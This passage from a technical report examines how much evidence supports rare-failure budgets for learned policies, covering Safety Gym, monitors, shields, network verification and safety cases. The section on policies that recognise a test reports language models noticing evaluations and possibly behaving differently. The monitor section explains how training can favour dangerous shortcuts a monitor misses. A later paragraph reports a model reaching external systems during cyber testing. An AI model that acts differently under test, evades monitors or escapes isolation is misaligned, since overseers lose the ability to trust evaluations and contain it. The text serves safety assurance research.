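Ray and colleagues also introduced Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot must reach goals, press buttons or push a box while avoiding hazards. Each unsafe step adds 1 to the cost of an episode. Episodes last 1,000 steps and the cost budget is 25, so the robot may be unsafe for up to 2.5% of an episode. They measured costs during training, in batches of 30 episodes for the simpler robots and 60 for a four-legged one, and trained each algorithm three times.

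The budget has hardly changed since. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) kept the limit of 25 and reported ten evaluation rounds over three training runs. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) also used 25, with ten training runs and 128 evaluation episodes for each final policy. Tetteh and Fleming used a limit of 25 and ran 100 episodes.

Suppose that one of these tests had used a cost of 1 for a catastrophe, and that no catastrophe had occurred. The zero-failure bound gives the strongest claim the developers could make:

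| Clean episodes | Highest violation probability, 95% confidence | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | One Safety Gym batch |
| 100 | 3% | Tetteh and Fleming's evaluation |
| 128 | 2.3% | CRAX |
| 3,000 | 10⁻³ | Claim accepted for Sizewell B's primary protection software |
| 30,000 | 10⁻⁴ | ONR's ceiling for one computer-based system |
| 3 million | 10⁻⁶ | A budget of one in a million |

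To compare these results with aviation's limits, episodes must be converted to hours. If a robot takes ten steps a second, a 1,000-step episode lasts 100 seconds, and 100 episodes without a violation total less than three hours of operation. They would support a limit of about one violation an hour. Even a budget of 10⁻⁶ per episode equals 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is 36,000 times aviation's limit for a catastrophic failure and too high for SIL 1, the lowest safety integrity level in IEC 61508.

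One hundred episodes can be enough for the common, mild costs the benchmarks usually measure, but the benchmarks were not designed for rare catastrophes. In Tetteh and Fleming's example, the average cost of 10 would have a typical error of about 3, so the test would show fairly clearly that the policy meets a budget of 25. The test would be unreliable if the cost were concentrated in a few terrible episodes. A policy that violates the constraint at all 1,000 steps in 2.9% of episodes, and has no cost in the rest, has an average cost of 29, but about 5% of the time it would complete 100 episodes with no cost. So even 100 episodes with no cost don't quite demonstrate that a policy meets the benchmark's own budget.

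Current algorithms often exceed these budgets anyway. Ji and colleagues tested eight constrained algorithms on 20 navigation tasks, and more than half of the 160 combinations went over the limit. *SB-TRPO* (2025) sets the permitted cost to zero, but its results table separates methods by whether at least half of their episodes are safe. The length of the test is still some way from being the field's main obstacle.

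A much longer test would be practical in simulation. Checking a budget of 10⁻⁶ would take 3 million episodes of 1,000 steps, or 3 billion steps. Tomilin and colleagues trained each policy for 500 million steps, so the test would take about as many steps as six of their training runs. A budget of 10⁻⁹ would take as many as 6,000 training runs. On a single real robot, 3 million of the 100-second episodes above would last nine and a half years. Simulation avoids that wait, but the simulator may not match the real robot closely enough for the result to carry over.

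### Why training has the same difficulty

Training has to estimate the policy's cost too, and it has fewer episodes for the purpose because the policy keeps changing. A common approach, the Lagrangian method, multiplies the cost by a penalty weight λ and subtracts the result from the reward. After each batch of episodes, the algorithm adjusts the weight:

new λ = λ + η × (measured cost − *d*), but never below zero

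where η sets the size of the adjustment. If the policy is over budget, λ should rise and make violations more expensive.

With a budget of 10⁻⁶ and a batch of 10,000 episodes, the measured cost is nearly always zero:

| True violation probability | Batches with no violation |
|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶, exactly on budget | 99% |
| 10⁻⁵, ten times the budget | 90% |
| 10⁻⁴, a hundred times the budget | 37% |

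A policy at ten times its budget therefore appears to comply in about nine batches out of ten, and in the other a single violation gives a measured cost of 10⁻⁴, ten times the true rate. The estimate is correct on average, so λ would move in the right direction over millions of episodes if the policy stayed fixed. But the policy changes after every batch, and most batches contain no information about which actions lead to a violation. If risky behaviour earns more reward, the policy can drift towards it until violations appear in most batches, at around a hundred times the budget.

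Safety Gym's training runs were far shorter than that. The simpler robots trained for 10 million steps, or 10,000 episodes. If a policy had a 10⁻⁵ probability of a violation in each episode, there would be a 90% chance of no violations during all of training.

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated humanoid to stand without falling, using fewer than 300,000 episodes. The median agent they tested fell about once in 110,000 episodes, so it would take about 330,000 episodes, more than were used in training, to have a 95% chance of seeing even one fall. They note that existing constrained methods suit costs that appear frequently and are not designed for constraints that only rare events would violate.

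### Retraining and choosing among checkpoints

Like any software update, retraining restarts the count of clean episodes unless the developer can justify carrying the old ones over. Reusing the same algorithm is not enough to justify this, because training starts from random values and explores at random.

Two studies of PointGoal1, a task in which a simulated robot drives to a series of goals, disagreed about which of two algorithms met the cost budget of 25. Ji and colleagues reported average costs of about 23 for TRPO-Lagrangian and about 28 for CPO, while Tetteh and Fleming measured 47 for TRPO-Lagrangian and 19 for CPO. The two teams trained separate policies and may have used different settings, so both results could be correct, but an algorithm's published results are weak evidence about the next policy it produces.

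Testing several policies and keeping the best also weakens the evidence. Developers save copies of a policy at intervals during training, called checkpoints, and often choose among them by their test results. Suppose that a developer tests 20 checkpoints for 100 episodes each, and that every one of them violates in just over 3% of episodes. Each has nearly a 5% chance of a clean run, so the chance that at least one gets through is

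1 − (1 − 0.048)²⁰ ≈ 62%

The developer would then claim 95% confidence in a rate below 3%, although no checkpoint has a rate that low. With 50 checkpoints, the chance of making this false claim would be 91%. Trying different training settings and keeping the policy with the best safety record has the same effect.

One solution is to choose a checkpoint and then test it on new episodes, which brings the risk of passing a bad policy back to 5%. Another is to require twice as many clean episodes from each of the 20 candidates. For a budget of 10⁻⁶, testing only the chosen checkpoint takes 3 million new episodes, while testing all the candidates takes 120 million in total. But if the chosen checkpoint fails and the developer moves on to the runner-up, the risk rises above 5% again.

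Choosing among checkpoints would do no harm if all of them were safe, but an ordinary test may not show whether they are. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 checkpoints of their humanoid. In a random test, 36 never fell, so the test could not rank them. The researchers then ran 160,000 episodes for every checkpoint, 8 million in all, which took 231 days of processor time. These runs showed that reliability had gone up and down during training and that the last checkpoint was not a reliable choice. A developer who released the final policy would have avoided the selection error but might have released a worse policy.

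### Policies that recognise a test

All these calculations assume that a policy behaves the same way in a test as in use. This is reasonable for a small network that balances a robot, apart from any differences between test and real conditions. It is less safe for a language model agent, because the model may detect that it is being tested.

*EvalDetectBench* (2026) gave language models transcripts and asked whether each came from an evaluation or from real use. The leading models did much better than chance. Four open-source models scored between 0.78 and 0.81 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This shows that models can tell the difference when asked, but not that they notice it unprompted or act on it.

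*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports, from Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.7, that the model, unprompted, mentioned being tested in roughly 9% of transcripts in one alignment evaluation. It also describes work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which training against scheming reduced covert behaviour but made models more aware of their situation. Some of the reduction may therefore have come from models recognising the test.

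The evidence on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports Abdelnabi and Salem's finding that artificially raising or lowering a model's awareness of being tested changed its safety-relevant behaviour, but the size and direction of the change varied between models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. It also cites an outside evaluator who declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

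A policy that never commits a violation when it recognises a test weakens the evidence, as does an oracle that misses some failures. If the policy recognises a fraction *r* of test episodes, the zero-failure bound rises from 3/*n* to 3/((1 − *r*)*n*). To reach the same bound, the test must be about 10% longer if *r* is 9%, and ten times as long if *r* is 90%. The 9% figure for Claude is not an estimate of *r*, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, or mention it and behave as usual.

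Researchers who can see inside a model have one way to check whether it behaves differently in tests. *A Calibrated Instrument* describes an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to act differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activations so that it behaved during the test as it did with real users. That worked on a model with a known, deliberately trained habit. Where test and real behaviour differ, *The Evaluation Differential* recommends narrowing the safety claim to what the evidence covers. For a cost budget, this could mean claiming only that the model complies under test conditions.

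### Denser costs

One remedy for rare violations is to train on a surrogate cost, a more common event that tends to precede them. If a car comes within a second of a collision in one episode in 100, and one in 10,000 of these near misses ends in a crash, the crash probability is 10⁻⁶ per episode. A batch of 10,000 episodes would almost never contain a crash, but it would contain about 100 near misses to train on.

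Surrogate costs help much less with the final test. Measuring the near-miss rate to within 20% would take only about 10,000 episodes, but the developer also has to know how often a near miss becomes a crash. Showing with 95% confidence that at most one near miss in 10,000 becomes a crash takes 30,000 near misses without a crash. At one near miss per 100 episodes, that is 3 million episodes, the same number as the direct test. Starting simulated episodes from near misses would be quicker but would miss crashes that happen without one.

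Training can also change the relationship between near misses and crashes. A policy that learns to keep its distance from every car it detects will have fewer near misses, but just as many crashes with cars it doesn't detect. Its surrogate cost could fall by 90% while its crash rate hardly changed.

Somebody also has to choose the surrogate. *AutoCost* (2023) automatically searches for an additional cost to eliminate violations in Safety Gym tasks. *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2025) learns one from people's verdicts on whole episodes. Its model scores each step according to its contribution to a violation, and the product of the scores is the probability that the episode is still safe. In their experiments, this improved compliance with the constraint and needed less feedback than other methods, even when some verdicts were wrong. But the model needs examples of unsafe episodes to learn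 what they have in common, and 10,000 episodes at a failure rate of 10⁻⁶ would probably contain none. *Recovery RL* starts from a collection of recorded violations, which is practical only if somebody can produce them safely.

Other methods keep the original cost but use more than its average. Tetteh and Fleming found that the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget for five standard algorithms on three navigation tasks. They then tried four kinds of stricter constraint, some aimed directly at the worst episodes, on navigation tasks crowded with hazards. As the constraints tightened, the robots earned almost no reward, but the average cost of the worst tenth on PointGoal1 was still above about 130, against a budget of 25.

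On two simulated running tasks, several methods brought the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes within budget without losing much reward. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that this is possible where a policy can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and successful. These results don't extend to very rare events, however. A violation with a cost of 1 in one episode in a million would raise the average cost of the worst tenth to just 10⁻⁵, and 100 evaluation episodes would almost certainly not include one.

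Statistical models of the largest costs address rarer outcomes. *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) fits such a model to extreme samples and replays those samples more often during training. It reports a lower probability of violations than methods that constrain the average cost. Because the method learns from extremes that have already occurred, it is better suited to costs that grow gradually, such as excess speed, than to failures with no milder version.

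*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) takes its name from an inequality that needs only the average cost and its standard deviation σ. The probability that the cost exceeds its average by *k* or more is at most

σ² / (σ² + *k*²)

The inequality requires no assumption about the shape of the tail, but it is very conservative. To guarantee that the probability of exceeding the limit is at most 10⁻⁶, the limit has to be 1,000 standard deviations above the average. If a policy's cost averaged 10 with a standard deviation of 5, the limit would have to be about 5,000.

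### Learning from less reliable policies

Uesato and colleagues found a different source of information about rare failures. A policy fails often early in training, and developers usually have records of those failures. The researchers used them to train a second network to predict which starting conditions were dangerous, then tested the finished policy mainly in those conditions. To estimate its failure rate, they corrected for the extra danger by importance sampling. The median results were:

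| Task | Method | Episodes to find one failure | Episodes to estimate the rate within a factor of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated driving | Random testing | 1,000 | 11,000 |
| Simulated driving | Failure predictor | 5 | 750 |
| Simulated humanoid | Random testing | 110,000 | 510,000 |
| Simulated humanoid | Failure predictor | 33 | 15,000 |

The last column is for 95% confidence. Finding a failure became 3,100 times faster for the humanoid, but measuring the failure rate became only 34 times faster, because a good estimate has to cover every kind of failure in the right proportions. Among the 50 checkpoints, the policy selected using the predictor was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing.

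This is probably the most useful remedy for a developer who wants to reject bad policies quickly. Accepting a good policy is harder, because an estimate that may be wrong by a factor of three must be below about 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ to support a budget of 10⁻⁶. The method also assumes that the finished policy fails in ways related to how earlier policies did. If late training introduces a new kind of failure, the estimate will usually be too low.

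Uesato and colleagues could check for this because their simulations took little enough compute to run 5 million random episodes for driving and 20 million for the humanoid. For developers who cannot run that many, they suggest running random tests alongside the predictor and using the random result if it includes several failures, which at worst doubles the amount of testing.

### Evaluating a policy from old records

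A developer may want evidence about a new policy before running it. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) describes the problem of high-confidence off-policy evaluation, in which the developer uses data from other policies to bound the new policy's performance at a chosen confidence level. For a cost budget, the developer wants an upper bound on the expected cost.

The standard method is importance sampling, which weights each recorded action by the new policy's probability of taking it divided by the old policy's. If the old policy braked in 10% of similar situations and the new one would brake in 50%, each record of braking counts five times. *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (2020), which applies the method to single decisions, warns that the estimate varies widely when the old policy rarely took the action. The weight of a whole episode is the product of the weights of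 its steps. If the new policy were 1% more likely than the old one to take each of 1,000 recorded actions, the episode's weight would be 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000.

The same paper calculates its confidence limits with an inequality by Maurer and Pontil. When none of the *n* records contains a violation, the upper limit at 95% confidence comes to about

8.6 × *b* / *n*

where *b* is the largest value that a weighted cost could take. If the two policies are identical, *b* is 1, and supporting a budget of 10⁻⁶ takes 8.6 million clean episodes, nearly three times as many as a direct test. If weights can reach 10, it takes 86 million. The method can still be worthwhile, since the old policy may have produced its records in the course of ordinary work and nobody has to risk running the new one. It is much more practical for a budget of 1% than for one in a million.

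*Bootstrapping with Models* aims to use less data. It combines a learned model of how the environment responds to actions with the bootstrap, which draws many new samples from the existing records and measures how much the estimate varies between them. The resulting limits are only approximate. The bootstrap's weakness is clearest when violations are rare. If a developer has 10,000 episodes without a violation, every resample will also contain none, so the bootstrap on its own puts the upper limit at zero.

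*Accountable Off-Policy Evaluation With Kernel Bellman Statistics* (2020) uses the value function, which gives the expected future total from each situation, instead of multiplying weights. The method finds the highest and lowest results among all value functions in a chosen class that fit the data. Its guarantee holds only if the true function belongs to that class. If the class contains only fairly smooth functions, it may exclude the true function for a policy that is safe almost everywhere but crashes in one narrow range of conditions, because that policy's expected cost spikes there.

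## Monitors, proofs and safety arguments for learned policies

A strict failure-rate target applies to the whole system, so a learned policy doesn't have to meet it alone. Developers often add a runtime monitor, a separate and usually simpler component that checks the policy's commands and can override them. When it does, a fallback controller takes over, though it may only be able to brake to a stop. This arrangement can reduce the testing needed from millions of hours to thousands, but only if the monitor catches the mistakes that this particular policy makes.

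### Multiplying two modest claims

Suppose a warehouse robot may cause at most one serious collision in 10 million hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. Demonstrating this directly would take 30 million hours without a collision. The developers run two shorter tests instead:

1. They run the policy without its monitor for 30,000 simulated hours, and it issues no dangerous commands. This gives 95% confidence that it issues them at most 10⁻⁴ times an hour.
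2. They give the monitor 3,000 dangerous commands, and it stops every one. This gives 95% confidence that it misses at most one in 1,000.

If the fallback always works, the collision rate is at most 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷ per hour. To support a cost budget of 10⁻⁶ per episode by the same method, a developer could run 3,000 clean episodes and 3,000 clean demands instead of 3 million clean episodes.

A bad component can pass each test up to 5% of the time, so the developers can be only 90% confident that both claims are true. For 95% confidence in both, they need about 36,900 clean hours and 3,690 clean demands. They can be more confident in the claim about the product, because the product can stay below 10⁻⁷ even if one of the two claims is false. If the tests are independent, a robot that exceeds the limit would pass both at most 0.25% of the time.

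The bigger worry is that the 3,000 test demands may not resemble the dangerous commands that the policy issues in operation. Suppose nine in ten of those commands are ordinary misjudgements, and the monitor misses one in 1,000 of them. The rest occur when glare blinds a camera that the policy and the monitor share, and the monitor misses half of those. Overall, the monitor misses about 5% of the dangerous commands, and the collision rate is about 50 times the limit.

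If the policy issues a dangerous command once every 10,000 hours, collecting 3,000 of them to test the monitor takes 30 million hours, exactly as long as the direct test. Developers therefore have to get dangerous commands some other way, such as taking them from earlier, less reliable versions of the policy or corrupting good commands. Either way, they are guessing how the finished policy will fail, and they may have to guess again after retraining it.

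Training can also make the mismatch worse. Suppose a dangerous shortcut earns extra reward and the monitor is active during training. The policy keeps the extra reward only when the monitor fails to stop it, so training favours versions of the shortcut that the monitor can't detect. A monitor that misses one in 1,000 of the testers' commands could miss nearly all of those the policy has learned to issue.

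The fallback can also add failures. If one emergency stop in 1,000 goes wrong, the total failure rate doubles to 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. Needless stops add risk too. If the monitor raises a false alarm once an hour and one sudden stop in a million causes a serious collision, false alarms alone add 10⁻⁶ serious collisions per hour, ten times the whole allowance.

A very simple monitor avoids the problem of matching the demands. Littlewood and Rushby argue that developers can multiply the policy's failure rate by the probability that the monitor contains any fault, because that probability doesn't depend on which commands arrive. A check that the robot stays below a speed limit might be simple enough for this, but a second neural network that looks for pedestrians would not be.

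### What a monitor can check

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote model safety arguments for autonomous systems on behalf of Dstl, the British defence ministry's research laboratory. Their monitor combines three kinds of check, which they call guards:

- An environment guard checks that the system is operating in conditions it can handle. A photocell on a drone, for example, can detect bad light.
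- A health guard checks the learned component itself, such as whether its answers are stable.
- A behaviour guard checks that inputs and outputs stay within set limits, such as a maximum speed for the weather.

The template keeps machine learning out of the guards so that engineers can verify them by conventional methods. Recovery can range from a brief course correction to a return to the starting point. A vehicle also needs a plan in case it loses all its sensors, and the simplest is to slow down and stop.

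One kind of health guard makes many small changes to the parts of an input that matter most, then counts how often the network's answer stays the same. If a tiny change switches the answer from "pedestrian" to "lamp post", the system shouldn't rely on that answer. But a network can consistently give the same wrong answer for an object that was missing from its training data, so this check can't replace an environment guard. Engineers can also train a network to output a confidence score. The score isn't a probability, so they have to find a safe threshold by testing, and find it again whenever the model changes.

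Monitoring works only if someone can define a safe and useful region of operation in terms simple enough to check. A formula for safe following distance can define this region for a car behind another car, but it is hard to imagine an equivalent formula for a care robot deciding whether a person on the floor has fallen or is exercising. Bloomfield and colleagues also warn that a tiny change in a learned component's input can sharply change its output. The monitor may not react if both outputs are within its limits.

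### Shielding and run-time assurance

In reinforcement learning, a shield is a monitor that blocks unsafe actions. Researchers compute it from a model of the environment and a precise rule, such as "never hit the obstacle ahead". For each situation, they work out which actions leave the policy at least one safe way to continue. The shield either offers the policy only those actions or replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one.

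A car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. The shield therefore blocks any action that would leave the car less than 40 metres from a stationary obstacle at that speed. Within the model, this guarantee is absolute rather than statistical. On ice, where the car might brake at only 2 metres per second squared, it would need 100 metres, so the shield would let it get too close to stop in time.

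A shield can also operate during training, so the policy can explore without causing real violations. But unless the developers penalise blocked actions, the policy is unlikely to learn to stop proposing them. It may then issue dangerous commands at a rate far above 10⁻⁴ per hour, and nearly all of the safety will depend on the shield.

Aviation engineers call this kind of design run-time assurance. ASTM's standard F3269 describes it for aircraft with functions too complex to verify by the usual methods. A monitor checks the aircraft's state, and a switch gives control to a recovery function when the aircraft approaches a limit. The monitor, switch and recovery function need rigorous design assurance, but the complex function can have less. Bloomfield and colleagues adapted their design from an aviation proposal of this kind.

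Switching to a recovery function avoids much of the difficulty of certifying a neural network, provided the recovery function can always keep the system safe. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so the switch has to happen while a safe manoeuvre is still available.

### Proving what a network will do

Testing checks only a sample of a network's inputs, while a proof can cover every input in a range. Much of the research on such proofs has used ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers stored its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which they worried would be hard to fit into certified avionics. An experimental version replaced the table with 45 neural networks that took up less than 3 megabytes in total.

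Each network has 300 units in six layers and about 13,000 parameters. It takes five numbers describing the positions, headings and speeds of two aircraft, and recommends a weak or strong turn to either side, or no turn. Earlier certification work on the system used 1.5 million simulated encounters. Even if none of them had failed, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate would be two per million encounters.

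In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) set out to prove properties of these networks instead. Each unit either passes its input on or outputs zero. Once every unit's setting is known, the rest is linear arithmetic, but 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations of settings. The Reluplex algorithm considers both settings of a unit only when it has to, and it often had to do so for only about a tenth of the units before it could eliminate the rest.

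Most of the best current tools calculate bounds on the output and divide the problem when the bounds are too loose. A network with two units and one input *x* between 0 and 2 is enough to show how:

*y* = max(0, *x*) − max(0, *x* − 1)

The goal is to prove that *y* is never negative. The first term is at least 0 and the second is at most 1, so *y* is at least −1, which doesn't prove it. The tool then splits the range at *x* = 1. Up to 1, the second term is zero and *y* = *x*, which is never negative. Above 1, *y* = *x* − (*x* − 1) = 1. So *y* is not negative for any input, including the infinitely many that tests would leave out.

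Katz and colleagues checked ten properties. They proved that the advice from 42 networks is never "no turn" in certain encounters with an intruder directly ahead. Proving another property for 41 networks took about 110 hours of computing, and the checks on the remaining four ran out of time. One check found an input on which a network disagreed with the original table, and the researchers planned to retrain that network. A further property failed on 35 networks, but the researchers later decided that the behaviour was acceptable, so the fault was in the requirement, which a proof can't detect.

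The tools have improved greatly since then. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu cases, with a limit of 116 seconds per case. They proved the property in 139 cases and found a counterexample in the other 47. The overall winner was α,β-CROWN, which had also won in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

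The 2026 competition also included much larger networks:

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Cases settled by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet image classifiers | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 178 of 200 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

A network's size is a poor guide to the difficulty of a proof, because some of the VGG-16 cases change only one pixel. The properties for image classifiers are also much narrower than those for ACAS Xu. They typically require that small changes to one picture do not change the network's answer, so each proof covers that picture and its near-copies.

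The results on ordinary pictures are still poor when measured against a failure-rate target. One network in the competition, specially trained to be provably robust, classified 84% of its test pictures correctly, but α,β-CROWN could prove for only 66% of them that tiny changes to the picture would not change the answer.

### From the network to the world

Verification tools have bugs too. In the main part of the 2026 competition, NeuralSAT, the runner-up in 2025, gave 94 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN gave one such answer and 3,164 correct ones. Vibecheck gave none in 3,108 answers, although its developers describe it as "vibe-coded", meaning that an AI system wrote much of the code. Even if those cases were a random sample, 3,108 answers without an error would only support an error rate below about one in 1,000.

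The true error rates could be higher, because the organisers often learn that a proof is wrong only when another tool finds a counterexample. One tool, ACT, claimed proofs in all 200 cases involving vision transformers (image networks built like language models), while α,β-CROWN managed 123. The designers of that benchmark had removed most of the cases with counterexamples, and they warn that it may not expose unsound tools. ACT may be better at these cases, but its perfect score is weak evidence of that. The organisers eventually want every tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check.

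Rounding is another problem, because many verification tools reason about exact numbers while the computer running the network rounds them at every step. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that an answer very close to a limit can depend on the software and the order of the calculations. A proof about a network may therefore not hold exactly for the copy running in a vehicle.

The gap between giving correct advice and avoiding a collision is much larger. Each ACAS Xu property concerns a single run of the network, but during an encounter the network gives new advice every second, and each turn changes its next input. Bak and Tran (2022) analysed whole encounters in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*. They started from every possible collision and worked backwards, one second at a time, to see whether the aircraft could have got there from a safe distance.

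They rounded the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings to a grid so that they could run the network on every relevant grid point. They also made generous assumptions, including perfect sensors, instant compliance with the advice and an intruder that flies in a straight line. They still found encounters in which the original networks, without rounding, let the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other at the same altitude. With tighter limits on the aircraft's own speed, they could prove the rounded version safe.

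These collisions are consistent with the 2017 proofs, which covered rules about individual pieces of advice. Without a proof that those rules are enough to prevent collisions, a network could obey all of them and still lead an aircraft into one.

For language, the property that tools check can also differ from the one designers want. One set of competition cases concerns small networks that classify sentences, such as questions about whether a chatbot is human. The networks should classify paraphrases the same way, but the tools can't check every paraphrase directly, so they check a box of numerical inputs around the paraphrases that the designers collected. The best tools found violations in 662 of 1,080 boxes. Some of those violations may not correspond to any real sentence, and a new paraphrase may fall outside the box.

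When a proof rules out a failure under certain assumptions, the remaining risk comes from cases where those assumptions are false. Suppose a proof shows that a car never hits a stationary obstacle if its brakes work as assumed, and that ice makes this assumption false in 1 hour in 10,000. If the car crashes in 1 in 100 of those hours, its crash rate is 10⁻⁶ per hour, even though the proof is correct.

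### Giving the budget a role in a safety case

Tests, monitors and proofs each support only part of the claim that a system is safe. A safety case sets out how they fit together. Bloomfield and colleagues build theirs from claims, the evidence for them, and arguments explaining why the evidence is enough. They also list "defeaters", which are specific reasons why a claim might be false or its support inadequate. For the warehouse robot, the main entries might be:

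| Claim | Main evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The cost counts every serious collision | Hazard analysis and accident records | A kind of harm that nobody thought to score |
| The policy issues a dangerous command at most 10⁻⁴ times an hour | 30,000 clean simulated hours | A simulator without wet floors |
| The monitor misses at most one in 1,000 | 3,000 clean demands and a proof about its code | Test demands unlike the policy's own |
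| The fallback stops the robot safely | Brake tests and maintenance records | A heavier load than in the tests |
| The claims survive retraining | Repeated tests of each new version | A new kind of mistake |

The cost budget applies to the second claim. If an episode lasts an hour, the developers can set the budget at 10⁻⁴ per episode instead of 10⁻⁷, because the monitor accounts for the remaining factor of 1,000. If the policy were exactly on budget, a batch of 10,000 training episodes would contain about one violation on average, so the policy would have something to learn from. The budget is a design requirement that training helps to meet, but the evidence that the policy meets it has to come from hours without a violation after training.

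The first claim is easy to neglect. When someone replaces "the robot is safe" with "the robot meets these requirements", Bloomfield and colleagues want a separate argument that the requirements are well defined, complete and valid. For a cost budget, this means showing that the cost measures the harm people care about. If the cost leaves out blocked fire exits, for example, a robot could regularly block one and still stay within its budget.

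Safety cases for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, are much less developed. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, call the debate about them "nascent". The intended use of a model is hard to define when millions of people can use it for almost anything, and many of the possible harms have no natural failure rate.

Developers can make narrower claims, such as that a model under test can't reach outside computers. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), an unreleased OpenAI model accessed external systems during internal cyber testing. The company tightened model isolation, network access and permissions, and paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards. In a safety case, an event like this would defeat the claim that the barriers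 work and every conclusion that depended on it. Further tests showing that the model behaves well wouldn't repair the argument, because the fault was in the barriers.

### Objections to safety cases

The main objection to safety arguments is confirmation bias. Nancy Leveson, of the Knight and Leveson experiment, has argued that people asked to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, when they should look for ways it could be unsafe. The loss of a British Nimrod patrol aircraft in 2006, which killed 14 people, is a well-known example. An official review found that the people preparing its safety case had widely assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway.

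Defeaters are partly a reply to this objection, since they require the people making the safety argument to write down how they might be wrong. Bloomfield and colleagues also suggest writing a counter-case that tries to refute the claim. They held two workshops to look for defeaters, with defence officials and outside experts from the United States and Germany. Such criticism helps most if the critics are independent and can delay the system's release. A developer who chooses which doubts to list and decides when each has been answered can still produce a reassuring document while serious doubts remain.

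Templates carry a related risk, because a developer can fill in the blanks without thinking. Bloomfield and colleagues contrast a template for a will, where a lawyer has already done the thinking, with one that provides only a structure. They chose the second kind for autonomous systems, but a hurried developer could still fill it in as if the thinking had already been done.

The other common objection is that a safety case can give exact figures for its parts but none for the whole. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that calculating confidence in a complete argument is "very much a research topic". In many cases, they expect assessors to deal with each doubt until they judge it insignificant, and then to call the remaining confidence "adequate". That judgement is weak support for a target of 10⁻⁷, because small doubts can add up. If a case depends on 20 claims and each has a 1% chance of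 being false, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 20%.

The doubts exist whether or not anyone writes them down. A written argument doesn't reduce them, but it shows a regulator where they are. A more practical response is to limit the damage if the argument is wrong. Where the likelihood of a machine-learning failure is hard to quantify, Bloomfield and colleagues suggest assuming the worst case if necessary and gaining experience through a limited first deployment. The warehouse could start by running its robots behind a fence, where a missed command would damage shelves rather than injure people.
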